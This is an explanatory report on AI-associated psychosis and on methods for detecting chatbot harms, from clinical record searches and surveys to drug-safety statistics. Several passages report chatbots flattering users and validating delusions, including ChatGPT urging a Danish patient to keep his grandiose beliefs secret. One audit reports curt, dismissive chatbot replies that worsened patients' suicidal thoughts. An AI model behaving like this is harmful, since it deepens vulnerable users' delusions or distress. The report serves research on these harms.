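Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 (60.7%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients with neutral interactions (17.6%) and 8 of the 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented use of it (28.6%). Bergson and colleagues think people early in a psychotic illness may be particularly vulnerable. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that these patients are "hungry for answers" because they are trying to make sense of strange new experiences.

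That explanation is plausible. A person who has had schizophrenia for 15 years may have learned to doubt a thought that a 22-year-old is having for the first time. But differences in how clinicians write notes could also explain part of the pattern. Clinicians take a long history and look for a trigger when someone arrives with a first psychosis, so they are more likely to hear about a chatbot. A patient who has attended the clinic for years has many more routine appointments at which ordinary use, such as asking ChatGPT for a recipe, might come up. Patients in the AI psychosis group were also younger than those with delusions about AI but no documented use (median ages 27.5 and 36.5), and first episodes are more common in younger adults.

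"First episode" also doesn't mean that these patients had been well before. Of the 28 patients, 24 had a history of outpatient treatment and 16 of psychiatric hospitalisation, so at least 13 of the 17 in a first episode must have had outpatient treatment. At least 14 of the 17 were not classified as catalyst cases. The typical patient seems to have had existing psychiatric problems and was becoming psychotic, and the chatbot may have made that worse. This differs from the stories of healthy people driven mad by ChatGPT. Torous told Harvard that what clinicians see in emergency departments and outpatient clinics "seems very different" from what people fear from the popular press.

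Eight of the 28 patients had unspecified psychosis as their primary diagnosis, seven had schizophrenia and seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features. A claims study that searched primary diagnoses for the codes F20–F29 would have found about 19 of the 28. It would have missed the patients with bipolar disorder, one with psychotic depression and one whose psychosis clinicians attributed to drugs or alcohol.

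The 28 patients make up 0.013% of those who received mental health care, or 1.3 in 10,000. The 11 cases of delusions in the Danish search come to about 2 in 10,000, which is reasonably close given how much the methods and patients differed. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure converges with OpenAI's weekly estimates for psychosis and mania (0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages). The resemblance means little, because OpenAI counted flagged users and messages, while the Vanderbilt figure counts patients whose clinicians mentioned chatbot use at some point in more than three years. Olsen and colleagues' 38 patients come to exactly 0.07%, but the match with OpenAI's figure for users is also a coincidence.

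### Was it GPT-4o?

Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Critics have called that model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI acknowledged the problem in April 2025. The preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, reported in June 2026 that most patients had presented after the release of "the more sycophantic GPT-4o". The journal version reports more cautiously that the high number of cases coincides with documented sycophancy in GPT-4o, and that the study's design cannot establish causation.

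The increase is too large to be explained by the longer period covered after the release. The records cover about 17 months before the release and 23 months after it, so at a steady rate, about 16 of the 28 cases would have come afterwards. Instead, the rate rose more than fourfold, from roughly one case every four months to one a month.

Growing use of chatbots could account for much of that increase. The records searched start the day after ChatGPT's release, so the earlier period includes the months when the number of users was climbing from almost nothing. Use for mental health kept rising long after May 2024. Brown University (2025) describes a survey from February and March 2025 in which more than one in ten Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. By November, the share was about one in five in the survey by McBain and colleagues. Most of the Vanderbilt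 patients were older than that, but their chatbot use probably rose too. If four times as many patients used chatbots after May 2024 as before it, we would expect about four times as many cases even if the product had not changed.

Clinicians were also paying more attention to chatbot use. In 2023, a psychiatrist whose patient believed they had a grand mission might have written "grandiose delusions" without asking where the idea came from. By January 2026, more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists had described their experiences with patients' chatbot use to *The New York Times*, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). At Vanderbilt, clinicians had noticed these patients before anyone searched the records. Østergaard thinks greater staff awareness probably explains part of the increase in the Danish notes.

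Other details weaken the case against GPT-4o in particular. The notes named ChatGPT for only 15 of the 28 patients. GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default by late August 2025, so ChatGPT mostly ran on a different model for at least seven of the 23 months "after GPT-4o". GPT-4o may still have contributed, and tests of its replies give independent reasons for concern, including the high rate of delusion-linked behaviour that Moore and colleagues found. But the Vanderbilt dates would look much the same if every version of ChatGPT had been equally risky.

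The neutral interactions could help explain why psychosis cases rose. If mentions of recipes and homework in the notes also quadrupled after May 2024, wider use and more frequent recording would be enough to explain the rise. If those mentions stayed level, a change in the chatbots would become more likely. The comparison would be rough because only 17 patients had neutral interactions. Clinicians who had read about AI psychosis might also have started to record worrying conversations more often without doing the same for recipes.

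### What happens when clinicians ask

Both searches depended on what clinicians chose to write down. In a much smaller Nigerian study, *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* (Lindo, 2026), two clinicians at J-Shalom Hospital in Ibadan asked every patient about technology and AI as part of their routine interviews between April and August 2025. The audit, published in July 2026, covered 28 adults with anxiety, depression or stress. Twelve said something about AI was causing them stress. Seven of them cited a distressing interaction with a chatbot, while others worried about losing their jobs or had come across false health information.

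Three patients said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after a chatbot seemed to reject or dismiss them. Most research on AI-associated psychosis has looked for nearly the opposite harm, in which the chatbot agrees too much. Making chatbots less agreeable might therefore help some users and hurt others, especially if a user in crisis gets only a curt refusal.

Lindo reports the three cases as 25% of the 12 patients with AI-related stress, but they are 11% of all 28 patients (95% confidence interval about 4% to 27%). The patients themselves linked the chatbot to their suicidal thoughts, and depressed people are more likely to read a neutral reply as rejection. The audit excluded anyone with acute psychosis, so it provides no evidence about delusions. Its patient counts are also inconsistent, because 38 eligible patients minus the 7 who declined or were excluded leaves 31, not 28. Three cases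 in one small clinic are a reason to ask the same questions at other clinics.

In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) surveyed consecutive patients seeking psychotherapy at a university hospital in Essen, Germany, over a six-month period to learn which of them used chatbots for their mental health and how. They surveyed each patient only once, so the study does not show what happened to those patients later.

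### Two studies without results yet

A third large search of notes is planned or under way in London. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* lists a project by Hamilton Morrin, who also led the paper arguing that tests of single replies miss harm that builds up over weeks. He plans to search the trust's anonymised health records for mentions of chatbots to find out which groups of patients use them and for what. He then plans to examine a set of records from people with psychosis for signs that chatbot use came before their symptoms or made them worse. The project has no published results.

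It will have the same limitation as the Danish and Vanderbilt searches. A keyword search finds a harm only if a clinician thought the chatbot worth mentioning in the notes. Suppose Joanne had recovered in June, stopped using the chatbot and become psychotic again two years later. The second doctor might have no reason to ask about conversations from 2026, and a search of his notes would then miss the connection. These searches are therefore more likely to find patients who are still using a chatbot when they fall ill than patients whose harm is delayed.

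Chat logs could fill in some of what the notes leave out. In January 2026, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) announced that researchers there and at Stanford University planned to compare patients' logs with their mental health history and treatment records. By the autumn, according to UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, they were inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics to send in their conversations. There are no results yet.

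An earlier UCSF case shows what a chat log can add to a clinical note. A woman who had worked on large language models went several days without sleep while using a chatbot heavily, and became convinced that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. She had no history of psychosis, but she was taking a prescribed stimulant and had a tendency towards magical thinking. Her log showed that the chatbot had told her a full download of her brother's consciousness was impossible. After she urged it to use "magical realism energy", it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging in real life. A clinical note might have mentioned only heavy chatbot use, but the log shows that she and the chatbot built the story together, as the co-author category describes.

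Karthik Sarma, the psychiatrist who leads the new study, thinks heavy chatbot use may sometimes be a symptom of the illness, just as one of his patients takes many showers when becoming manic. He considers it unlikely that a chatbot could cause psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but says it might hasten or worsen an illness that was already coming. Comparing dated messages with dated treatment records could help to distinguish these possibilities, for example by showing whether a patient's writing became disorganised before or after her chatbot use increased. However, patients who agree to share their logs may differ from those who refuse, since a patient who believes a chatbot has given her a secret mission has a reason to keep her logs private.

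### The closest thing to a claims study

The closest existing study to a claims analysis is *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked users of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, about their medical care. They compared 169 active users with 73 people who had signed up but used it at most once in six months. All of them had at least one chronic physical condition, such as high blood pressure or chronic pain. Three of the four researchers work at Slingshot AI.

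Active users and non-users were about equally likely to have seen a doctor, therapist or psychiatrist, or to have visited an emergency department. But 9.5% of active users reported two or more urgent care visits, compared with 23.3% of non-users. Among people who took prescription medication for their condition, 91.7% of active users said they took it always or most of the time, compared with 76.4% of non-users. If the chatbot had led many of its regular users to abandon treatment, we would expect active users to report more urgent care visits and less regular medication use than non-users.

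However, the comparison is weak evidence of benefit. Only 4.5% of invited active users and 0.7% of invited non-users completed the survey. Active users had used the app for at least six sessions, so people who felt worse after three and deleted it were in neither group. People organised enough to keep using a chatbot may also be better at taking their tablets regularly. The researchers compared the groups on 17 main outcomes, which makes it more likely that one or two differences arose by chance.

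Van Swearingen and colleagues name claims-based research as a next step. Claims would show whether the active users really made fewer urgent care visits, and pharmacy fills would be a more reliable record of their medication than their memories. Claims would also include people who didn't answer the survey, if researchers could match the company's user list to insurers' records. Claims would not show whether Ash caused any difference.

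## How could chatbot use be recorded well enough to study?

In 2025 a Danish family took a man in his twenties to a psychiatric emergency department because he was behaving erratically. He had spent two days walking around the grounds of parliament, expecting something to happen on the stock market, and had just contacted several prominent politicians to offer his help. He mentioned that some of his ideas had developed while he was writing to ChatGPT, but nobody asked him more about it. He kept up the conversation with ChatGPT throughout his stay and left the ward on the fifth day. His psychiatrists learned what the conversation contained only about six months later.

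The case came to light by accident, when the man read a newspaper article about delusions linked to chatbots and contacted the journalist. The article said that the paper's search for Danish cases had found none. With the man's consent, his psychiatrist then read the whole chat log. Three months before his admission, he had uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT encouraged the idea and urged him to keep it from people who didn't understand him.

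His psychiatrists also used the log to choose between a brief psychotic disorder (F23.0) and a manic episode with psychotic symptoms (F30.2). They decided on mania once they saw how grandiose his beliefs had been, so a search limited to the psychosis codes F20–F29 would miss him.

The psychiatrists who published the case in August 2026 agree with the patient that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and did not use drugs. But he was also finishing a thesis while several relatives were seriously ill, and the twenties are a common age for a first manic episode, so one case can't establish whether ChatGPT was the cause. The case is much clearer evidence of how information gets lost, because he told the right people about the chatbot on the day he arrived and they still had no useful record of it when he left.

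### How much the notes leave out

The search of Danish psychiatric notes by Olsen and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often chatbot use reaches the files. Chatbots appeared in the notes of 126 of 53,974 patients, or 0.23%. For comparison, MIND's *Zorgelijk of kansrijk?* (2025), a survey by the Dutch umbrella organisation for people with mental health problems, found that 38% of 771 people with present or past problems had used generative AI to talk about them. If the same share of the Danish patients had done so, there would have been about 20,600 users, and the notes would have captured 126 of them:

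0.23% ÷ 38% ≈ 0.6%, or about one user in 160.

This capture rate is only illustrative, because the two groups differ. Some differences make the rate look too low. MIND recruited volunteers through its own panel, newsletters and social media, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. It also surveyed them in September 2025, when chatbots were far more common than in 2023. The Danish notes start three months before ChatGPT's release, and a patient last seen in early 2023 had hardly had time to use it. However, the Danish patients had a median age of 27, while the Dutch respondents were 49 on average, and younger people use chatbots more, which makes the rate look too high. It also looks too high because some of the 126 Danish patients had used a chatbot only for practical tasks, which MIND did not count.

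Other surveys would give a higher capture rate. KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, found that 16% of US adults had sought mental health information from AI in the past year, which would imply a rate of 1.5%. MIND cites a survey in which one in ten Dutch people aged 16 to 34 had consulted a chatbot about psychological problems, which would imply 2.3%. The notes could have captured half of the users only if about one Danish patient in 200 had used a chatbot, and all of these surveys found much higher rates of use.

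Patients whose notes never mention a chatbot may therefore still have used one. If the Dutch figure applied in Denmark, more than a third of such patients there would be users.

### Asking every patient

Diel and colleagues avoided most of this problem by asking every new patient at their psychotherapy clinic in Essen about chatbot use. From October 2025 to March 2026, the clinic asked, "have you used an AI chatbot to consult it about mental health?", and gave ChatGPT as an example. Of the 812 patients who answered, 245 (30.1%) said yes. That is about 130 times the share of Danish patients whose notes mention a chatbot, although some of the difference must come from the later date.

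Another 236 patients skipped the question. A model based on age, sex and diagnosis predicted that 29.5% of them had used a chatbot, but it could not account for people who skipped the question out of embarrassment. The true share could be anywhere from 23%, if none of the 236 had used a chatbot, to 46%, if all of them had.

The clinic also learned things that rarely appear in notes, such as whether patients had turned to a chatbot during a personal crisis. Of the 197 users who answered that question, 121 had, and 82 of those had found it unhelpful. Patients decided for themselves what counted as a crisis, so the 121 were not necessarily all in danger. Clinicians then interviewed the patients and recorded their diagnoses, so by adding a few questions, the researchers got data on chatbot use and ICD-10 codes for the same people. Only five patients had a psychotic disorder (two users and three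 non-users), too few to learn anything about psychosis.

Patients seldom mention their chatbot use unless asked. In Bernaerts and colleagues' sample of the Belgian public, 64% of chatbot users who were in therapy had not told their therapist about it, compared with 88% of those who had been in therapy in the past. The 64% figure is the better guide because some people in the second group may have finished therapy before they started using a chatbot. McBain and colleagues surveyed young Americans and found that 16.4% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or physician.

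Lack of contact with doctors does not seem to explain this. In the same survey, young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had 1.9 times the odds of having asked a chatbot for advice, after adjustment for age, sex and other characteristics. *Generative AI use before medical visits* (2026) reports that 428 of 519 people in a Polish social media survey who had used AI before a medical visit said they had not informed a physician. The paper cautions that this is not a true rate of non-disclosure, because the survey did not confirm that the visits took place. Patients may not mind being asked about AI use, though, since 72% of all respondents thought physicians should ask.

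Many clinicians hear about chatbots from at least some patients. In an American Psychological Association survey described in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, 77% of psychologists reported that their patients used AI. But a psychologist with 40 patients would count toward that figure after hearing about it from only one. Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026) report in *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of research on patients' use of chatbots, that asking about AI use is not yet standard when a patient starts treatment.

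### What a useful record would contain

Even a truthful "yes" gives much less information than the pharmacy claim for Joanne, the invented patient from Ohio, which lists the drug name, quantity and date. In Essen, the people who said yes included 69 who had consulted a chatbot once in the previous three months and 14 who did so several times a day. A record of chatbot use for a study of delayed harm should give the product, model version, purpose, dose (how much and how often) and dates.

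Even the product can be hard to establish. Of the 241 Essen users who gave details, 54 did not name one. The version is harder to establish, and few patients know which one they used. Diel and colleagues recorded only brand names and asked about lifetime use, so "ChatGPT" could mean anything from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Companies announce when they release and replace their models, so a researcher could often work out the version from the dates of use and whether the patient paid for a subscription, but would still have to guess for paying customers who could choose between several models. Diel and colleagues also recommend recording whether people typed or spoke, and note that memory and customisation settings can change how a chatbot behaves.

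A person's reasons for using a chatbot can change over time. The Danish patient had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks before he uploaded his diary. A study of emotional use should therefore use the date he began to discuss personal matters as his start date, rather than the date he opened his account.

"Daily" is too vague a measure of dose because it could describe one message a day or Joanne's three hours a night. In the Belgian public sample, 42% said their conversations usually lasted 5 to 15 minutes, and 18% said more than half an hour. Multiplying the usual length by the number of conversations per week would give a rough weekly total. A good record for Joanne would show that she used the free version of a general chatbot for emotional support, began in February or March, had reached about 20 hours a week by April, and was still using it when she arrived at the emergency department in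 May.

### Ways to obtain it

No single method supplies all of this for a large and representative group. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine intake questions with structured fields | Fair for product and purpose, weak for hours and start dates | A minute or two per patient | Covers only people who seek care, and some will deny use |
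| Language models reading notes | Can find most mentions, but adds nothing to what clinicians wrote | Low, after careful checking | Clinicians write down worrying use more often |
| Surveys linked to records | Fair, if people answer before they fall ill | Moderate to high | Volunteers differ from people who refuse |
| Phone or app logs shared by consent | High for dates and hours; purpose requires the text | High per person | People with something to hide may refuse |
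| Company logs | Highest for version, dates and amount of use | Low to collect, but hard to obtain | The company controls access, and an account may not match one person |
| Billing codes | Good for the date of supply, poor for actual use | Very low | Covers only prescribed products |

Clinicians already have several sets of questions about chatbot use. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, suggests asking which models a patient uses, for what purpose, how often, and with what effect on work and relationships. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* (2026) also covers attachment to the chatbot and the patient's ability to tell what is real. In *Asking About AI*, Khazem and Rodulfo (2026) propose asking about chatbot use in every suicide risk assessment, after a case in which a young man used information from a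 chatbot to take an overdose. They say their questions are a starting point for testing and have not been validated.

If the answer goes in a structured field (a box with fixed options, like the ones many hospitals use for smoking), researchers can search it in seconds, whereas a sentence in a note is hard to count. The field should include "not asked" as an option, so that researchers don't mistake an empty box for a "no". If one minute per patient were enough, asking all 53,974 Danish patients once would take about 900 hours.

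The timing of the question also matters. If Joanne's doctors first ask about chatbots in May, she is already psychotic, and her answer may be part of the delusion. If her family doctor had asked in January, when he prescribed the antidepressant, and again at each follow-up, her answers would have come before the illness. Asking routinely would also record chatbot use among the many patients who never become psychotic, whom any study needs for comparison.

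Language models could improve on keyword searches of existing notes, because they can recognise descriptions of chatbot use that contain none of the search terms. Suppose a model read the Danish files, found all 126 patients whose notes contained the search terms and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. It would produce about 540 false flags, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. The model would still save a lot of work, because researchers could check 660 patients' flagged notes by hand but could not read all ten million notes. However, it would miss any chatbot use that clinicians never recorded.

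A survey linked to health records could reach people who are not in psychiatric care. Researchers might ask 20,000 insured adults about their chatbot use over the past month and request permission to link their answers to their claims. If KFF's figure of 16% applied to this group, about 3,200 would be users. The claims would show later admissions even among people who never answered another questionnaire, as long as they kept the same insurer. The researchers would need to repeat the survey because habits change quickly.

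Logs are far more precise than memory. In the Danish case, the log showed when the patient uploaded his diary and the order in which his delusions developed. Data from his smartwatch showed that he had generally slept about eight hours a night, which is unusual in mania and which he might have found hard to recall accurately. A patient who does not want to share her conversations could share only the time and length of each one, which would show how much she used the chatbot and when, but not why. Logs from one app would also miss deleted conversations and those on other products.

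Chatbot companies could supply the same details for millions of people, along with the exact model version, which no patient could give reliably. But companies generally don't know who later went to hospital, and they record use by account, which is a problem because families may share an account and one person may have several. Someone who uses ChatGPT without an account may leave nothing that a researcher could match to a health record. Companies also have a stake in the findings, so it would be better for independent researchers to run the analysis. Legal or technical barriers may also prevent a company from sharing the data at all.

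### Billing codes and prescribed apps

Since January 2025, Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, has used three billing codes for digital mental health treatment. According to *Understanding Digital Mental Health Treatments*, guidance from Noridian, a company that processes Medicare claims, G0552 covers supplying a device and teaching the patient to use it. G0553 covers the first 20 minutes a month that a clinician spends managing the treatment, and G0554 covers each further 20 minutes. The FDA must have cleared the device, and a clinician must prescribe or order it as part of a treatment plan. In 2026, the codes extend to digital therapies for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, according to the *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

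These rules exclude ChatGPT, Replika and nearly all other chatbots. Even for an approved product, codes G0553 and G0554 count the minutes the clinician spends, not the minutes the patient spends using it. An analyst could see when a patient received an app, but not whether the patient ever opened it.

Few clinicians have used the codes so far. Healthcare Brew's *Data shows growing use of new Medicare codes for digital therapeutics* (2025) reports that the codes appeared in 184 visits by 99 patients in the first quarter of 2025, in data covering more than 330 million people. Monthly visits rose from 48 in January to 85 in March. Clinicians have to buy the product before seeking reimbursement, and they often don't know how much they will receive because Medicare has not set a national price.

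Researchers have nevertheless linked the use of prescribed apps to insurance claims. In 2021, Velez and colleagues studied reSET-O, an app that delivers behavioural therapy to people who take buprenorphine for opioid addiction. They compared claims for 351 patients for up to six months before and after the patients started the app, and found that hospital stays and emergency visits fell.

The fall in hospital stays is weak evidence that reSET-O works. People often start treatment when they are at their worst, so many would have improved anyway, and the app's maker, Pear Therapeutics, had an interest in the result. But the method could just as well have detected a rise, so it is a useful model for studying harm.

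The study was possible because clinicians prescribed reSET-O much like a drug, to a named person and with a start date. That route has since narrowed. Healthcare Brew reports that Pear went bankrupt in 2023 and that its chief executive blamed insurers' refusal to pay. For a general chatbot, either the company or the user would have to supply the name and the start date.

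## Which drug safety methods could find a harm nobody had predicted?

The reSET-O researchers chose in advance to count hospital stays and emergency visits. But a new medicine may cause an illness that nobody thought to count, so drug regulators also use two other methods. They collect spontaneous reports, in which a patient, clinician or company chooses to report a suspected harm, and look for products with unusually many reports of one kind. They also carry out active surveillance, searching existing health data on a schedule for excess harm, without waiting for reports. Either method can produce a signal, which then needs a separate test of whether the product caused the harm.

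### Twenty reports of psychosis

The FDA runs one database of suspected harms from drugs and another for medical devices. It has none for general chatbots, so the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a database holds 20,200 reports about many products, and 200 of them name a particular chatbot.

| | Reports of psychosis | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | a = 20 | b = 180 |
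| All other products | c = 400 | d = 19,600 |

Psychosis makes up a tenth of the reports about the chatbot but only a fiftieth of the reports about other products. Analysts often express this difference as a reporting odds ratio:

(a/b) ÷ (c/d) = (20/180) ÷ (400/19,600) ≈ 5.4

The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 8.7. Under a common rule, a product and an illness count as a signal if there are at least three reports of the pair and the lower end of the interval is above 1, so this pair would qualify. A computer can repeat the calculation for every pairing of product and illness in the database, so the method can find a harm such as psychosis without anyone suspecting it first.

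The ratio of 5.4 shows only that people who complain about this chatbot mention psychosis unusually often. It does not show that the chatbot makes psychosis 5.4 times as likely, because the 20 reports could come from 2,000 users or from 20 million, and many other people may have fallen ill without reporting it.

It is also very sensitive to publicity. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about chatbots and psychosis, and 40 readers report episodes that they would otherwise have kept to themselves. There are now 60 psychosis reports for the chatbot:

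(60/180) ÷ (400/19,600) ≈ 16.3

The ratio has tripled, although the chatbot is as dangerous as it was the week before. The new interval, 12.0 to 22.2, is also narrower relative to the estimate because there are more reports, so the result looks more certain even though it is less reliable.

Publicity can also hide a signal. If a privacy breach led 1,000 users to complain about the same chatbot, b would rise from 180 to 1,180 and the ratio would fall from 5.4 to 0.8, even though all 20 psychosis reports were still in the database. This could easily happen, because people use general chatbots for almost everything and could complain about almost anything. Analysts can reduce the problem by leaving out complaints unrelated to health, and they can check whether the ratio was already high before the news coverage began.

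### A support group's 185 accounts

The nearest equivalent for chatbots is a form on the website of the Human Line Project, the Canadian support group that also collects chat logs. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the responses the group received between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and responses with too little detail, they had 185 accounts. In 95 of these, people described their own experience, and in the other 90 a relative, partner, friend or other acquaintance described someone else's. Clinicians working in pairs rated the accounts, and a third rater settled disagreements.

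The raters found delusions in 102 of the accounts (55%). In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious, and grandiose beliefs were more common than persecutory ones. Of all 185 accounts, 105 described social isolation, 31 a job loss and 39 a hospital admission, 16 of which were involuntary. Four accounts from other people described a death by suicide. ChatGPT was involved in 126 cases, which may only reflect how many people use it.

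These are serious harms, but the accounts often gave the raters little information. Before the third rater stepped in, the pairs agreed in 71% of accounts on whether delusions were present, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. A short account written months later may not show whether someone firmly believed that the chatbot was conscious or was just playing with the idea.

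The accounts also differ a lot depending on who wrote them. Isolation appears in 84% of the accounts by relatives and others but 31% of the first-hand ones. The raters suspected a new mental illness in 59% and 32% respectively. Relatives may notice things that a deluded person doesn't, or they may write in only about the most dramatic cases.

The paper reports a previous psychiatric diagnosis in 32% of all accounts, but this figure is also easy to misread, because the form for relatives and others did not ask about earlier diagnoses. Among people describing their own experience, the figure was 55%. As in the Tennessee patient records, many of the people affected already had psychiatric problems.

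Most of the 86 accounts that gave a date for the start of the harm put it between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that GPT-4o's sycophancy came to light in April 2025, the same month ChatGPT gained memory across conversations. As with the Tennessee cases, growing use could also explain the timing. The form also opened in August 2025, so someone who fell ill that summer was probably more likely to find it and fill it in than someone who fell ill in 2023.

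The researchers call their work preliminary signal detection and say it cannot show how common the harms are or what caused them. It also cannot produce a reporting odds ratio, because every account is about a chatbot and the bottom row of the table requires reports about other products.

The accounts are still useful for planning a search of health data. Among the 64 people whose length of chatbot use was known, the median was 12 months, much longer than most trials. Only 55 of the 185 accounts (30%) mentioned seeing a health professional. Some of the other people may have seen one without saying so, but if most never saw one, most harms of this kind would never appear in insurance claims.

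Suicide features far more often in news coverage than in the Human Line Project's accounts. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with complete information on severity, 35 (57%) concerned a suicide, compared with 4 of the project's 185 accounts (2%). Journalists are more likely to write about a death than about a lost job, and several outlets may cover the same death. Only one of the 61 articles relied on police or medical documents, while 34 relied on chat logs or screenshots. A regulator who relied only on the news would worry mainly about suicide, rather than delusions, the main concern in the support group's forms.

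### How many would have fallen ill anyway?

Even a perfect collection of reports would need a background rate, which is how often the illness occurs without the suspected cause. If 30 people in every 100,000 have a first psychotic episode each year, then among 100 million chatbot users we would expect:

100,000,000 × 30/100,000 = 30,000 first episodes a year

These 30,000 people would fall ill even if chatbots had no effect. All of them would have used a chatbot beforehand, many on the day they fell ill, and some would have delusions about the chatbot. If the patient or a relative filled in a form in one of every 300 cases, there would be 100 alarming and sincere reports.

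The figure of 30 per 100,000 is a rounded estimate. Jongsma and colleagues pooled research from many countries in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (2019) and estimated 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year (confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7).

The right figure depends heavily on who the users are. Simon and colleagues examined first diagnoses of psychotic symptoms in five American health systems in 2017. After checking patients' notes, they estimated 86 per 100,000 a year among people aged 15 to 29 and 46 among people aged 30 to 59. At the higher rate, 100 million young users would have 86,000 first episodes a year. A researcher who expected 30,000 would find 56,000 more than expected and might blame the chatbot, even though the difference arose because its users were young and the American study counted more kinds of psychosis.

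None of this shows that chatbots are safe. If they raised the risk by a tenth, they would cause 3,000 additional episodes a year among the 100 million users, which would be a very serious harm. But there would be 33,000 episodes in total, and no individual report could show whether a chatbot had caused the episode it described.

OpenAI estimated that about 560,000 users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At the background rate of 30 first episodes per 100,000 people a year, 800 million users would have about 4,600 first episodes a week, and OpenAI's estimate is about 120 times that. Hospitals would surely have noticed if chatbots had made first episodes a hundred times as common, so new cases can explain only a small part of the estimate.

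Spontaneous reports work best when an illness is so rare, or follows a product so quickly, that a few cases are hard to explain any other way. First-episode psychosis is uncommon but not rare enough for this, and the harm of most concern here may take months to develop.

### Searching without waiting for reports

Active surveillance does not depend on who chooses to report a harm. FDA's main active surveillance tool for drugs is the Sentinel network, which grew out of a 2007 instruction from Congress. Sentinel's members store their records in a common format, so FDA can write one program that works on every member's data.

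A typical program uses pharmacy claims to find a drug's new users. It follows each person's records for a fixed period from the first claim, perhaps six months, and counts the diagnoses of interest. It does the same for people who started an older drug for the same condition. FDA then combines the members' counts. The results affect what FDA can legally require, because it can order a company to run a safety study only if it finds that reports and surveillance of this kind would not be enough.

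FDA could write the first step of that program for an app that clinicians prescribe and insurers pay for, but not for ChatGPT, so the next two examples use a hypothetical app of that kind.

### Looking every month

Suppose 33,000 people with no history of psychosis start using a prescribed mental health app. At the background rate, about 10 of them would have a first episode within a year. Analysts check the data every month, and by the end of the year they have counted 18.

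The analysts have looked at the data 12 times, and each look was another opportunity for chance to cause a false alarm. If they had planned to look only once, 18 events would be fairly strong evidence, because chance alone produces 18 or more only about 1.4% of the time when the expected number is 10. Waiting until the end of the year would solve the problem of repeated looks, but it would leave people exposed to a harm that might have been visible in April.

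Sequential testing lets analysts look repeatedly while keeping the total risk of a false alarm under control. At each look they calculate a score called the Poisson log-likelihood ratio, where c is the number of events observed and μ is the number expected:

c ln(c/μ) − (c − μ) = 18 × ln(18/10) − (18 − 10) ≈ 2.6

The score compares how probable the observed count of 18 is under two explanations. The first is that the app has no effect, so the true average is 10. The second is that the true average is 18, the value that fits the data best. The observed count is about 13 times as probable under the second explanation, so the score is 2.6, the natural logarithm of 13. If there are no more events than expected, the score is zero.

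The analysts then compare the score with a critical value that they fixed before they started. Martin Kulldorff, a statistician who helped develop the method, and Ivair Silva have published tables of these values. For surveillance that continues until 20 events are expected, the critical value is about 3.63, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at 5%. The app's score of 2.6 falls short, so there is no signal yet and the surveillance goes on. Twenty events would have been enough, with a score of 3.9. (The tables assume that analysts check after every event, so a team that looked once a month could use a somewhat lower value.)

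The score depends heavily on the expected number. If the analysts had expected 8 episodes instead of 10, the same 18 episodes would score 4.6 and raise an alarm. If they had expected 12, the score would be only 1.3. For a common drug, they can base the expected number on people who take a similar drug. For a chatbot, they would have to estimate how many episodes its users would have had anyway, which would be difficult because heavy users already tend to be more distressed than other people.

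### Scanning every diagnosis

Sequential testing usually follows a short list of outcomes, so it can find psychosis only if somebody has put psychosis on the list. Tree-based scanning, which Kulldorff and colleagues also developed, searches the whole range of diagnoses. Diagnosis codes are arranged in a tree, with individual codes grouped into broader categories, and the method tests both the codes and the categories. It can therefore detect a harm spread across several related codes, even if none of them looks unusual by itself.

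These are invented results for users of the prescribed app, with the same score as before calculated at each level.

| Code or group | Observed | Expected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F20, schizophrenia | 12 | 8 | 0.9 |
| F23, brief psychotic disorder | 12 | 6 | 2.3 |
| F29, unspecified psychosis | 14 | 8 | 1.8 |
| F20–F29, all of the above | 38 | 22 | 4.8 |
| F01–F99, all mental disorders | 520 | 500 | 0.4 |

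The excess is clearest in the psychosis group, because single codes have too few events and the 16 additional cases of psychosis are hard to see in the much larger total for all mental disorders. Grouping related codes would be useful for studying chatbots, because doctors may give a case like Joanne's (the invented patient from Ohio) any of several codes. A scan could also detect a harm that nobody is discussing, such as more road accidents among people who have been up all night talking to a chatbot.

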